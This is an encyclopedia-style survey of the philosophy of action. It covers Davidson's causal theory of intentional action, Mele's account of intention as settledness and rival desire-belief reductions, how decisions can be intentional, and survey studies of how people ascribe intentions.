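# Intention and Intentional Action: Settledness, Deviant Causation and the Dispute over Causalism

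## What separates an intentional action from something that merely happens?

An intentional action is something a person means to do, such as posting a letter, making a phone call or signalling a turn. Philosophers of action ask what these actions have in common and how they differ from sneezes, stumbles and twitches that nobody means to happen. They also ask about intention, the state of mind of someone who intends to post a letter tomorrow but has not yet acted. According to the most widely held theory, the causal theory, behaviour is intentional because the agent's own mental states (desires, beliefs, intentions) cause it in a suitable way. The American philosopher Alfred Mele has developed one of the most detailed versions of this theory, against opponents who deny that an action's causes make it intentional.

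Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the question its usual form in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), when he asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that they raise it. On a common reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry marks as contested, the point is that some risings of an arm are actions and others are not. If someone tickles a sleeper, for example, the sleeper's arm may go up, but the sleeper has not raised it. What is left over is whatever the waking person's movement has that the sleeper's lacks. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume all answered, roughly, that when a movement is an action, a desire, a volition or an act of will causes it. Modern causal theorists usually say that an intention causes it.

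Some philosophers reject the question of what remains when we subtract the fact that someone's arm rises from the fact that they raise it. Anyone who asks this assumes that raising an arm consists of a bodily movement plus some further ingredient, and that we could describe each without mentioning the other. These philosophers doubt that action can be divided this way, and if they are right, any search for the missing ingredient will fail.

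### One action, several descriptions

Grammar doesn't show which events are actions. "I danced" and "I contracted malaria" have the same form, but only dancing is an action. Some actions are also unintentional. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) distinguishes three ways of spilling coffee. In the first, a person tips out the cup on purpose, knowing it holds coffee. In the second, the person tips it out on purpose but believes it holds tea, so spilling the coffee is an action but not an intentional one. In the third, someone else jogs the person's hand, and the person performs no action, even though "I spilled the coffee" is still true.

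The tea drinker intentionally empties the cup, while the person whose hand is jogged does nothing intentionally. Davidson bases his test for action on this difference. A person is the agent of an event if what the person did was intentional under some description. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the arras but does not intentionally kill Polonius. Since the man is Polonius, there was only one killing, and it was Hamlet's act. The test also explains why mistakes are actions. Nobody can intentionally misread a sign, in the ordinary sense of "misread", but a misreading is still a reading, and the person was reading intentionally.

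In Davidson's best-known example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler to his presence. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man turned on the light intentionally but did not alert the prowler intentionally. If these are the same event, "intentional" cannot name a feature that the event simply has or lacks, as it has a time and a place. An action can be intentional under one description and not under another. "He turned on the light intentionally" is shorthand for saying that his action was intentional under the description "turning on the light".

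Not everyone counts actions as Davidson does. On a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry associates with Alvin Goldman, alerting the burglar is a separate action, which turning on the light "generates". Both sides agree on what matters for the causal theory, which is that alerting the burglar was something the man did, and that it counts as an action because of something he did intentionally.

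The man turned on the light by flipping the switch, and he flipped the switch by moving his finger. The series normally stops there, because moving his finger is a basic action (Davidson's word is "primitive"), one that a person does without doing something else in order to do it. Turning on the light is non-basic. One might object that he moves his finger by contracting muscles, or perhaps even by making something happen in his brain. Davidson accepts that the man does these things, but holds that doing something that makes his finger go down is moving his finger, not a cause of his moving it.

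Davidson goes further and holds that non-basic actions are basic actions under longer descriptions. A queen moves her hand, pours poison into the king's ear, and so kills him. If the killing were a second action caused by her hand movement, she would have caused herself to kill the king, and she would still have had something to do after emptying the vial. But she had nothing left to do, because the poison killed him without any further action from her. Davidson concludes that "we never do more than move our bodies", though he counts standing still and even working out a sum as bodily movements. This raises a puzzle, because the king may die long after the queen's hand stops moving, and it is odd to say that she has already killed a man who is still alive. Davidson recognized the puzzle and changed his mind about how to solve it.

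### From movements to reasons

The steps from finger to switch to lamp to startled burglar are cases of event causation, in which one event causes another, as a brick's striking a window causes it to break. Event causation explains how a person can do so much by moving so little. Joel Feinberg called this the accordion effect, because we can stretch the description of what someone did to include more and more of its results. We can do this only with actions. If a naval officer presses a button to call for tea and the button launches a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*, he sank the ship. If a wave had thrown him against the button, the sinking would not have been something he did.

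So event causation explains how agency extends from a basic action to its effects, but not what makes the basic action an action. It doesn't explain why pressing the button was the officer's action when falling against it was not. Davidson's 1971 essay "Agency" ends without an answer that avoids the notion of intention. This is Wittgenstein's remainder again, here the difference between the officer's moving his finger and the finger's merely moving. Causal theorists look for it in what led up to the movement.

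A desire and a belief are ordinarily among the things that lead up to an intentional action. To believe something is to take it to be so. Philosophers of action use "desire" broadly, for any state of wanting something, however faint. Davidson's term, "pro attitude", is broader and covers a sense of duty, an economic prejudice and a passing whim. Someone can desire something in this sense without judging it worthwhile. Davidson remarks that a man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and give in to it one day without believing, even then, that it was worth doing.

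Davidson calls the reason for which someone acts a primary reason. It consists of a pro attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action, under the description in question, is of that kind. In his example, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch would be a way of doing so, and he also alerts a burglar. His desire and belief show what he saw in flipping the switch, but not anything he saw in alerting the burglar. They are therefore a reason for the first and not the second, even though Davidson counts the two as a single action.

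People explaining an action rarely mention both the desire and the belief behind it. A gardener who says she is pulling up weeds because she wants a beautiful lawn leaves her listener to supply the belief that weeding helps. Desires are also less specific than the actions they lead to. A man who flips a switch does so at a precise moment and with a particular pressure, but he did not want exactly that flip, and many others would have satisfied him.

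A desire can last for years, so it may seem the wrong sort of thing to take part in event causation. Davidson replies that we often name a standing condition as a cause, as when we say a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect, on the understanding that some event triggered the collapse. With actions, the triggering event is often mental and undramatic, as when a driver who has wanted all along to get home safely notices the turning coming up and signals.

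### The causal theory and its two claims

With these terms in hand, the causal theory in its simplest form is short:

> An event is an intentional action if and only if suitable mental states of the agent cause it in the right way.

The "only if" excludes the rising of the sleeper's arm, because no desire or intention of the sleeper's caused it. The "if" is the bolder claim that having the right mental causes is enough to make a movement an intentional action. Since actions are intentional only under descriptions, the causes must also match the description. The man's flipping of the switch was intentional under the description "turning on the light" because a desire to turn on the light helped to cause it.

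Two phrases in the formula need explaining. By "suitable mental states", Davidson in 1963 meant a primary reason. Many later causalists give the central place to intentions, which they think cannot be built out of desires and beliefs, and Davidson himself came to agree that intending is a distinct state. The phrase "in the right way" is needed because a desire can cause the movement a person wants by a fluke, as when it makes them so nervous that they lose their grip. Spelling out this phrase is hard, and Davidson grew pessimistic about it. In 1963 he looked forward to a statement of sufficient conditions for intentional action, but by 1973 he thought that no one could define such action in causal terms without using the notion of intention itself. Many of his successors have nevertheless tried to supply the full analysis.

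"Causalism" names two different claims. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the view's fall and recovery, uses the word for a claim about explanation. If Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude, then his decision explains his kneeling by being a cause of it. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* (2004), a dissertation that argues against the standard case for causalism, uses the word for the claim that actions differ from other events in being caused by the agent's mental states. Speaks (2004), in *Wilson’s teleological alternative to causalism*, likewise uses it for the thesis that intentional actions "are constituted by their causes".

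The explanatory claim does not by itself establish the constitutive one. According to the explanatory claim, citing an agent's reason identifies a cause of what the agent did, just as citing a brick may explain why a window is broken. But the window would be just as broken if a hailstone had hit it. A burn, by contrast, is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. Only the constitutive claim answers Wittgenstein's question, because it holds that intentional actions are like sunburns in that they count as intentional because of what caused them.

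Davidson in his early work and Elizabeth Anscombe, who disagreed about much else, both identified acting intentionally with acting for a reason. Davidson also concluded, from the difference between merely having a reason and acting on it, that a person acts for a reason only when that reason causes the action. Together, these claims make causation by reasons part of what it is to act intentionally. But identifying intentional action with action for a reason is a substantial premise. Someone who thinks that people do some things intentionally and for no reason can agree with Davidson about how reasons explain actions and still need a separate account of what makes those other actions intentional.

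In *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, Alvarez (2013) divides the explanatory claim into two views. The weaker view is that explanations citing an agent's reason are causal explanations. The stronger view adds that the reason is itself a mental state or event that causes the action. In her example, a gardener waters plants at dusk because water evaporates quickly in bright sunshine. Her reason is a fact about water, not a mental state. Some causalists accept this point and keep only the weaker view. Accepting it need not undermine the constitutive claim. Even if the gardener's reason is a fact, her belief in that fact and her wish to save water may still cause her to pick up the can at dusk, and a causalist can hold that being caused in this way is what makes the watering intentional.

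Davidson revived causalism in 1963, when many philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein and Gilbert Ryle thought that reasons could not be causes. Mele defends it today and holds that a person who intends to do something is settled on doing it. Michael Bratman is also on the causal side, though he rejects Davidson's view of what intentions are and studies them as parts of plans that extend over time. Anscombe, a pupil of Wittgenstein's whose book *Intention* appeared in 1957, inspired the most important rival tradition, which starts from the special knowledge that agents have of what they are doing. The teleologists, including George Wilson and Scott Sehon, also reject causalism, but they explain actions by the goals at which agents direct them and deny that such explanations are ultimately causal.

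## How does intending to do something differ from wanting to do it?

People who intend to do something usually also want to do it, at least in the broad sense of "want" that philosophers of action use. Mele denies, however, that intentions reduce to desires and beliefs, and so denies that an intention is simply a desire that has prevailed over competing desires. If intentions did reduce in this way, causal theorists could keep describing the causes of action as Davidson did in 1963, in terms of desires and beliefs, and "intention" would be a convenient label for some arrangement of the two. Mele's argument relies on settledness, which means having one's mind made up about what to do.

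### Ed's insult

Some desires, such as a desire for world peace, are obviously not intentions, because they are desires that something be the case. The serious candidates are action-desires, which are desires to do something. In *Springs of action*, Mele (1992) gives the example of Ed, who was recently insulted. Ed wants to respond in kind more than he wants to let the insult pass, and judging by how he has behaved in similar situations, he thinks he probably will. But he has moral qualms and is still deliberating about whether to do it.

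Someone who intends to do something is settled on doing it. Ed is still asking himself whether to retaliate, so he is not settled on retaliating and does not intend to. An intention therefore cannot simply be an action-desire that is stronger than its competitors. Adding a belief that one will probably act does not help, because Ed has that belief too. He bases it on his past behavior, much as an acquaintance might, and a person can make that kind of prediction while still undecided about what to do.

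A critic might doubt that Ed's desire to retaliate is the stronger one, since his qualms are keeping him from making up his mind. Tolvanen (2019), in *Intentions in tension*, raises a similar doubt about another of Mele's characters, a mother with agoraphobia who is more motivated to miss her son's wedding than to attend it, but who is getting treatment. Perhaps, all things considered, she most wants to attend without the phobia. But if this reply is extended to Ed, nobody could say which of his desires was strongest until he had finished deliberating. We could then learn nothing about his present state of mind from the claim that intentions are strongest desires.

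In another of Mele's cases, Alan wants to humiliate Carl at a party later that day more than he wants anything incompatible with doing so. He thinks it would be wrong and decides to resist, but he remembers that such efforts have worked only about a quarter of the time, so he believes he will probably humiliate Carl. If intending were having the strongest desire plus a belief that one will probably act on it, Alan would intend to humiliate Carl just after deciding not to. Michael Ridge, who defends a reduction, replies that if Alan did humiliate Carl, nobody would believe he had not intended to. But as Tolvanen points out, Mele's claim concerns Alan's state of mind well before the party. By the time Alan acts, he may have acquired the intention he lacked earlier.

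Mele also argues that people can be settled on something they are not most strongly motivated to do. A boy intends to cut his hand in a ceremony of blood brotherhood, but to his surprise, fear stops him. The process that led him to intend the cut did not, according to Mele, also make cutting what he was most strongly motivated to do. This is weaker evidence than Ed's case. Tolvanen objects that if the fear surprised the boy, it may not have been among his motives when he formed the intention. But Mele still connects motivation to action. In *Motivation and Intention*, Mele (1996) defends, against Hugh McCann, combining his own view of intention with the thesis that what people intentionally do at a given time is linked to what they are then most strongly motivated to do.

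### The executive attitude

To say what Ed lacks, Mele separates the content of an intention from the attitude a person takes to that content. The content is a plan, which in the simplest case has a single step, such as pushing a window closed. People can take many attitudes to a plan. They can admire it, think it too complicated or hope that nobody ever carries it out. Ed could picture his retort in detail and relish it, and so have a plan for retaliating, without intending to retaliate. Mele calls the attitude of someone who does intend the executive attitude, and to have it towards a plan is to be settled on carrying the plan out. (Where the plan is to refrain from something, such as voting in tomorrow's election, the person is settled on not violating it.)

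Being settled in this sense requires very little. What Mele calls "thin settledness" is a state that will start the appropriate action in favourable conditions unless the person revokes or revises it. It doesn't depend on how firmly the person is settled, how long the state lasts or how it came about. If Ed settles at noon on retaliating and changes his mind at one o'clock, he still had the intention for an hour, just as someone can believe something for an hour before finding out that it is false. Davidson likewise holds that a present intention need not be anything like a resolve.

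Alonso (2024), in *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, argues that intention as such is less stable than philosophers usually suppose, and that having a reason for an intention makes it more stable. In one of his examples, someone sits in a coffee shop doodling for no reason. They intend to doodle, since they would go back to it if someone interrupted to ask the time. But they stop when a friendly neighbour walks in, so that they can chat, and they would have stopped for almost any other reason. If they had been doodling to avoid an unpleasant neighbour, they would have been slower to stop.

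### Bratman and Velleman on settling a question

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) observes that people often settle on plans in advance, and that these plans help them coordinate their actions over time and with one another. He takes intentions to be typical elements of such plans. In later work, he describes several features of the commitment involved in intending that ordinary desires lack.

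Intentions control conduct in a way that desires do not. In Alonso's example, you want to see a film tonight and know that the local theatre is showing it. When the time comes you still want to see it, but you stay at home with a novel because that is what you had settled on. Nothing is wrong with your desire. If you had intended to see the film, and the intention had lasted and nothing had interfered, you would at least have tried to go. People also do not normally reopen a question they have settled by forming an intention unless they learn something relevant. Intentions constrain further plans too. Bratman can want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, knowing that he cannot do both, without being irrational. Intending to do both would be a mistake, because the two intentions could not belong to a single plan consistent with what he believes.

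Ed's desire to retaliate has none of these features. He doesn't yet need to work out when or how to retaliate, and he can, without inconsistency, make plans that would rule it out.

J. David Velleman agrees that intending settles a question but thinks that settling it involves a belief. Alonso (2017), in *Intending, Settling, and Relying*, explains that Velleman distinguishes two kinds of settling. An intention "actually" settles whether a person will do something by tending to make them do it. It "notionally" settles the matter in that the person regards it as closed, which for Velleman partly consists in believing that they will act. Someone whose goal is to win a fellowship may work hard for it, but the goal does not settle whether they will get it, and they do not think it does. Bratman, by contrast, holds that people can be settled on a course of action, and plan further on that basis,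 without believing that they will succeed.

Velleman can accept Mele's verdict on Ed, who believes he will probably retaliate but has settled nothing. For Velleman, a belief about one's future behaviour is an intention only if it tends to make itself true and the person adopts it because they want it to come true. Ed's belief comes from his track record, and he could hold it while wishing it were false. But Velleman then gives this special kind of belief much the same role that Mele gives to the executive attitude.

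### Can desires and beliefs do the job?

In 1963 Davidson thought that the phrase "the intention with which he did it" did not refer to a state. If a cook adds sage to a stew with the intention of improving its taste, Davidson thought this involved only the cook's primary reason and the action it causes. He assumed that intending to do something later would then be simple to explain. He later wrote that he had been wrong, and that intending had turned out to be the hardest of these notions to understand and the one on which the others depend.

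The difficulty comes from what Davidson calls pure intending, which need not involve any action. If a man digs a pit with the intention of trapping a tiger, we can point to his digging and his reasons for it. If he intends to trap a tiger but has done nothing about it yet, there is no action to explain, so his intention must be a state he is in. Davidson also saw no good reason to limit this state to people who have not yet acted. Someone writing the "a" of "action" seems to have the same attitude to writing the whole word as they had just before they began.

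Other philosophers worked out the reduction in more detail. As Tolvanen reports, Robert Audi proposed in 1973 that people intend to do something if and only if they believe they will (or probably will) do it, want to do it, and have no incompatible want that is equally strong or stronger. (Further clauses cover temporarily forgotten wants.) Ed meets all these conditions, and Mele first criticized Audi's analysis in a short paper, Mele (1988), *Against a belief/desire analysis of intention*. Wayne Davis found a different fault. In his example, someone has pushed John out of a helicopter over a trout pond. John expects to scare the fish when he lands, and he wants to, because his arch-enemy is fishing there. He too meets Audi's conditions, but he hardly intends to scare the fish.

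John's desire to scare the fish is unconnected to his belief that he will. Davis therefore proposed that people intend something when they believe it will happen, and believe this because they desire it and think the desire will motivate them to bring it about. This excludes John, and it may exclude Ed, whose belief rests on his past behaviour. But Ed could easily have concluded that he will retaliate from how badly he wants to and what he knows such desires usually make him do. He would then meet Davis's condition while still deliberating.

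In 1998, Ridge tried to supply the missing element by adding a desire not to deliberate further unless new information comes to light. This still seems too weak, because a person can want to stop going over a question without being able to settle it. Tolvanen notes that Ridge does not require the desire to stop deliberating to be stronger than the desire to continue.

The most developed recent attempt leaves out the desire to stop deliberating. According to Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, such a desire would make people keep watch on their own thoughts, which is not what happens when they make up their minds. He follows David Hume in holding that desires direct attention as well as motivating action. On his account, a person intends an outcome if:

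1. they desire it;
2. they believe that a certain situation will arise, and that behaving in a certain way in that situation would make the outcome more likely;
3. if they came to believe that the situation had arisen, the desire and the belief would cause them to start behaving in that way without any further reasoning about what to do.

Ed does not yet satisfy the last condition if he would still have to think it over when he met the person who insulted him.

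Sinhababu also explains Bratman's marks of intention without adding a mental state beyond desire and belief. On this account, desires control conduct when they combine with beliefs about means. People seldom reconsider their intentions because, as with their beliefs, nothing has prompted them to. They rarely form conflicting intentions because they usually believe they will do what they intend, and they do not plan for situations they do not expect to be in. In Sinhababu's example, Mike has no desire at eight in the morning to go to the library, but he believes that at noon he will intend to go and will go. This belief keeps him from planning anything else for noon, even though he does not yet intend to go.

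Sinhababu claims a further advantage for his view in cases where intentions give way. Susie has thought things through and intends to break up with Robert tonight, knowing exactly how he will plead with her. When he does, she reconsiders, although she has learned nothing new. Sinhababu explains this by saying that vivid sights and sounds strengthen a desire in a way that merely knowing about them does not. Bratman's view is consistent with the case, because he can say that intentions only tend to resist reconsideration, but Sinhababu offers an explanation of why some intentions last longer than others.

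Sinhababu's account has more trouble with Alan. Suppose that the sight of Carl would make Alan humiliate him without further thought. Alan then meets all three of Sinhababu's conditions for intending to humiliate Carl, even though he has decided not to. Sinhababu claims that the conditions are sufficient for intending, so one such case would refute him. He could reply that Alan has two conflicting intentions, since he allows that this occasionally happens. Mele would say that Alan has one intention and a strong urge to act against it, which seems more natural.

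### Intention as judgement, and equally good options

Davidson later held that an intention is a judgement that an action is desirable, not a prediction that one will do it. A sailor who sees a squall coming intends to shorten sail because it would be a shame to capsize, which is a reason to shorten sail but not in itself evidence that the sailor will. Judgements of desirability come in two forms. Wanting something sweet corresponds to a *prima facie* judgement, that an action is desirable in so far as it is eating something sweet. The same action may be undesirable in so far as it is eating something poisonous. An intention is an *all-out* judgement, that an action of some kind is desirable without qualification, given what the person believes about the future. Davidson wants to go to London next week but does not intend to, because the trip would interfere with other things he wants more.

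On this view, Ed has made several *prima facie* judgements about retaliating but not yet an all-out one, which fits Mele's description of him well. The view is very different from Davidson's 1963 account. Davidson still counted both intending and wanting as pro attitudes, but he denied that intending is a form of wanting. Hossein Khani, in *Davidson on Pure Intending*, classes the later account as non-reductionist.

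The judgement view has difficulty explaining choices between equally good options. The traditional example is Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally tempting bales of hay. In Bratman's version, a driver bound for San Francisco can take Route 101 or Route 280 and has equally good reasons for each. People in this position generally pick one and drive on. A driver who settles on Route 101 cannot have made the all-out judgement that it is better, since the driver thinks the two routes are equally good. If the judgement is only that taking Route 101 is desirable, the driver can make the same judgement about Route 280, and would then intend to take both routes while knowing that this is impossible.

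*Future intentions, plans, and the problem of Buridan's Ass* raises both objections against Davidson and argues that bringing plans into practical reasoning, as Bratman does, fails to solve the problem. A plan to reach San Francisco favours neither road. Mele's view does not explain how the driver picks one either, but it allows the driver to be settled on Route 101 without judging it to be better.

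After the driver picks the other route, the reasons are still evenly balanced, yet swerving towards Route 280 at the last moment without learning anything new seems to be a mistake. Bratman's explanation is that the earlier intention now affects what it is rational to do. If intentions were only desires and beliefs, we would expect the choice to be as unstable as the balance between the desires. Sinhababu accepts that choices are sometimes this unstable, and describes Tanya, who switches between vodka and tequila several times on her way to the bar. But many people who pick between equally good options stick with their choice, which is easier to explain if settling on an option involves more than wanting it.

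### Is settledness just another name for intention?

Saying that Ed is not settled on retaliating explains why he does not intend to retaliate only if "settled on retaliating" means more than "intending to retaliate". The usual way to show this is to identify settledness by its functions. People who are settled on doing something stop deliberating about whether to do it, start working out how, turn down incompatible plans and, when the time comes, act without having to make up their minds again. We can look for each of these effects without first asking whether the person intends anything, so Mele's further claim, that one condition accounts for all of them, could turn out to be false. Sinhababu's Mike shows that one of the effects can occur without the others, since he keeps his noon free before he has any intention of going to the library.

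The reply leaves open what performs these functions. Sinhababu holds that in humans a suitably related desire and belief do, though he allows that other creatures' intentions might be made up differently. He argues that his view is simpler, since both sides already accept that desires motivate people and direct their attention. Gilbert Harman drew the opposite conclusion in 1976. The course notes *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View* quote his argument that no one had suggested a plausible reduction, and that it was more reasonable to treat intentions as "a real part of the causal and explanatory order". Sinhababu's account is a stronger candidate than the ones available then. But Ed's case defeats the simpler reductions, and later reductionists have avoided it only by adding conditions that come ever closer to describing someone whose mind is made up.

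### How people tell an intention from a desire

In *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, Malle and Knobe (2001) studied how people tell desires and intentions apart in others, leaving aside what desires and intentions really are. They gave students short sentences with a verb missing and asked them to choose the most suitable verb from a list. One group of 109 students chose from five verbs, and another group of 206 chose from six. Each list mixed desire verbs, such as "want" and "hope", with the intention verbs "intend", "plan" and "decide". They also coded several hundred uses of such verbs from NEXIS, a database of press articles.

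They found three differences, the first of which concerns content. In the press articles, 98 percent of intentions were about the person who had them, compared with 63 percent of desires. In the questionnaire, 94 percent of students chose a desire verb when the speaker seriously wanted someone else to be back by midnight, and 82 percent chose an intention verb when the speaker was the one to be back by then.

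Ed's desire to retaliate cannot be distinguished from an intention by its content, because retaliating would be his own action, so the other two differences are more relevant to him. Students tended to treat intentions as the results of reasoning. When a sentence presented Carl's large donation to charity as his way of showing his relatives that he was generous, 97 percent chose an intention verb for it, compared with 43 percent when the sentence said instead that he did not know much about charities. Students also looked for commitment, which Malle and Knobe, citing Bratman and Mele, define as having settled on a course of action. Signs of commitment include investing early, giving up alternatives and announcing a plan in public.

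| What the sentence described | Students choosing an intention verb |
|---|---|
| Going to a particular Thai restaurant, where others can find her | 96% |
| Going to a Thai restaurant perhaps, or almost any Asian one | 7% |
| Moving to Europe, having already given notice | 84% |
| Moving to Europe next year | 41% |
| Moving to Europe some day, a childhood dream | 15% |

These results support the functional reply, since the students were using evidence about what a person had done or was ready to do, not just swapping one word for another. But the results are evidence about how people use the concept of intention, and a reductionist can accept them all. The questionnaire was also long, and Malle and Knobe admit that it probably did not hold every student's attention, so the smaller percentages may be partly noise.

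Malle and Knobe take the three sentences about Europe as initial evidence that people think commitment comes in degrees. But the percentages show what share of students chose an intention verb, not how committed each student thought the woman was. The figures could have been the same if every student thought a person is either settled or not, but they disagreed about whether she had made up her mind.

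## How do people come to have intentions, and what do intentions then do?

Ed is wondering whether to return an insult, so he does not yet intend to return it or to let it pass. If he makes up his mind, he will acquire an intention by deciding. People acquire many other intentions without deciding anything.

### Deciding and merely coming to intend

Mele holds that deciding to do something is a momentary mental action of forming an intention to do it. In *Free Will and Science*, he describes this as "executive assent to a first-person plan of action", where the plan may be as simple as a representation of flexing one's wrist. Students who say they were up all night deciding to major in English were really deliberating, or fretting, and decided only at the end. The intention comes into existence in the act of deciding, not as a later effect of it.

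Mele gives his own intention to unlock his office door as an example of an intention acquired without a decision. He unlocks the door every morning, and on the morning he describes, conditions were normal, so he had no need to decide. If he had heard a fight inside, he might have stopped to consider whether to go in or walk away, and might then have decided to unlock it.

The difference between the two mornings is uncertainty about what to do, which Mele thinks helps prompt every decision. This uncertainty is a state of mind and not just a lack of certainty, since a rock lacks certainty about what to do without being uncertain. Uncertainty does not always lead to a decision. Someone may deliberate, conclude that one option is best and, if nothing tempts them the other way, come to intend it without making a decision.

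### How can a decision be intentional?

If people decide things intentionally, causal theorists need to explain what makes their decisions intentional. For most actions they can point to an intention to do that thing, but this does not work for deciding. Suppose Ed decides to let an insult pass. If he had already intended to decide to let it pass, his mind would have been almost made up, and he would have had little left to decide.

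Mele answers that Ed had a less specific intention, to decide what to do, and that this intention helped to cause his decision. In *Deciding*, Mele (2021) accepts the consequence that people intentionally decide to do particular things without intending to decide to do them. People try to decide what to do, and they may try to get themselves to decide on a particular course, but he argues that nobody actually tries to decide to do a particular thing.

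Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, raises a problem about how people control their decisions. A basketball player who intends to make a hook shot has an idea of what a successful shot looks like and can adjust the movement to fit it. But in a 1987 final, Magic Johnson had an open shot from a little too far out, with six seconds left, and had to decide whether to take it. An intention to decide what to do could not guide him towards shooting or waiting. Hugh McCann holds that a decision needs no earlier intention, because in deciding people intend to decide exactly as they do. Shepherd replies that this leaves unexplained how people control which intention they form. Galen Strawson concludes, more radically, that most decisions are not actions but a kind of rational reflex.

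Shepherd's solution compares deliberating to dancing. A skilled dancer hears the music change and swivels her hips. She had not planned the swivel, but it is intentional because her intention to dance and what she noticed together produced it. Someone deliberating likewise intends to decide what to do, and can use practised mental operations such as imagining, comparing and forming an intention. At some point the person attends to one of the plans, or to a reason for it, and recognises that it is time to adopt that plan. The general intention to decide then produces a specific intention, which gets its content from what the person was attending to.

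This explains how Johnson's decision could be a decision to wait when his earlier intention did not include waiting, but it is less clear that this gives him control over the outcome. If it just struck him that waiting was the thing to do, Strawson could still call the rest a reflex. But Strawson accepts that people intentionally set their minds to a problem and bring their thoughts back when they wander. Shepherd points out that Strawson then needs a special reason to deny that the last step is intentional too.

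Coffman (2022), in *Unsettledness and the intentionality of practical decisions*, defends the general principle behind Mele's answer, that every decision is intentional partly because of the content of some intention the person already had. Mele had offered a possible counterexample. A minute before noon, Al decides to toss a coin at noon. He never reopens the question, yet at noon he makes a fresh decision about the coin. Coffman argues that this is impossible, because people can decide only what they were unsettled about just beforehand, and Al was already settled. If a different intention had replaced his original one, he would have acquired it passively rather than by deciding.

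Coffman also doubts that the earlier intention has to be about deciding. Toddlers decide what to eat and wear before they have the concept of a decision, so they cannot intend to make one. Suppose you want a single piece of fruit and find an apple and a banana. You come to intend to eat one or the other, and this intention triggers your decision to eat the banana. In a review of Mele's book *Aspects of Agency*, Pereboom similarly holds that people typically aim to settle what they will do, such as whether to raise an arm, not whether a decision will occur.

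An intention to eat one of the two fruits explains why you decided, but not why you decided on the banana. Heeney (2024), in *Deciding Under a Description*, raises a similar dilemma for the view that an attitude towards deciding makes decisions intentional. Heeney argues that such an attitude either fails to explain why people decide on a particular action for the reasons that favour it, or rules out deciding on something without considering any alternative. This objection doesn't strictly apply to Coffman's proposal, because the intention in the fruit case is about eating, not deciding. But the proposal still needs your reasons for preferring bananas to explain why you chose the banana.

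### Intentions for now and for later

When Ann decides on Tuesday to attend a meeting on Friday, she forms a distal intention, an intention to do something later. If she decides to phone her mother now, she has a proximal intention. Proximal intentions also include intentions to start something at once, such as running a mile, and to continue what one is already doing. Some intentions are mixed, such as an intention to start a two-hour film now and watch it to the end in one sitting. Mele thinks proximal intentions can be unconscious, as when experienced drivers signal before a turn.

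Some philosophers doubt that proximal intentions are as common as this suggests. Ann Bumpus ties intentions to planning and reasoning about means, and argues that people do many spontaneous things intentionally without any relevant intention. George Botterill questions whether everyday psychology has a clear place for proximal intentions. Marcela Herdova denies that they play a role in neuroscience experiments where people press a button or flex a wrist whenever they feel like it.

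Mele, Nadelhoffer and Khoudary (2021), in *Folk psychology and proximal intentions*, gave 197 ordinary speakers short stories about actions that take little or no thought. The participants rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), how far they agreed that the person in the story intended to do something and that the person did it intentionally.

| What the person did | Average agreement: "intended to" | Average agreement: "intentionally" |
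|---|---|---|
| Al turned on his office computer, as on most days | 6.45 | 6.61 |
| Al made the computer crash | 1.40 | 1.45 |
| Beth slammed on the brakes to avoid a dog | 5.94 | 6.32 |
| Beth made her lunch fall off the seat | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| Carlos pressed whichever button he felt like pressing | 6.27 | 6.28 |
| Carlos produced a particular brain wave by pressing it | 2.08 | 2.18 |

These answers count against Botterill, since people readily ascribed intentions to Al and Carlos, who had done little or no practical reasoning. They are weaker evidence against Herdova, whose claim is about what produces the button presses, not how people describe them. Each participant also judged both statements about each action, which may have encouraged matching answers. In *On why proximal intentions need to remain snubbed*, Herdova (2024) still argues that other states can trigger some intentional actions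 and that intentions have functions besides triggering.

On the standard picture, a person at a meeting who has resolved to vote for a motion acquires a second intention when the time comes to raise a hand. Brozzo (2021), in *Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present*, thinks the first intention is enough. Someone who intends to raise an arm in ten minutes, and who keeps track of the time, will in ten minutes intend to raise it now. The first intention has to last into the action anyway. In an example of Brian O'Shaughnessy's, a swimmer decides on Monday to swim the English Channel on Tuesday. If that intention expired when the swim began, the swimmer would have no motive to go on.

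Brozzo's argument is persuasive where an earlier intention survives until the time for action. Mele holds that the proximal intention then takes over the content of the distal one, so it is hard to see what a second state would add. But Beth had no earlier intention to brake for a dog. "Proximal" and "distal" are still useful words for describing when a person intends to act, even if a single intention can be distal in the morning and proximal by the evening.

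### Bob checks his bank account

Mele illustrates what an intention does with Bob, who is checking his bank account online. Suppose Bob decided at breakfast to check it that evening. He has stopped asking himself whether to do so and can arrange the rest of the day around it, but he doesn't have to act yet. When evening comes, he intends to check it now.

According to Mele, Bob's intention leads him to check his account and not, say, to sing a song because it contains a plan, which partly determines which action results. Bob's plan includes clicking on the bank's link and then typing his ID and password into two boxes. People rarely give this much detail when they report an intention. "Ann intends to shoot pool tonight" may be short for a plan to play eight-ball with Bob at a particular bar, for a dollar a game, until it closes.

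Being settled on carrying out the plan motivates Bob to act, which the plan cannot do by itself. He starts checking the account when he becomes settled on doing so now. He keeps going as long as he remains settled on it, and if he changed his mind after typing his ID, he would stop there.

Bob also has to keep track of how far he has got. The information that he has entered his ID helps to cause him to go on to the password. Misinformation can do the same. If he wrongly thinks he has typed his ID, he will move on to the password too soon, and when the bank rejects the login he will have to go back. Mele calls this guidance, and it depends on Bob's comparing his progress with the plan. (Several causalists also use guidance to exclude flukes, in which an intention causes the right movement in the wrong way.)

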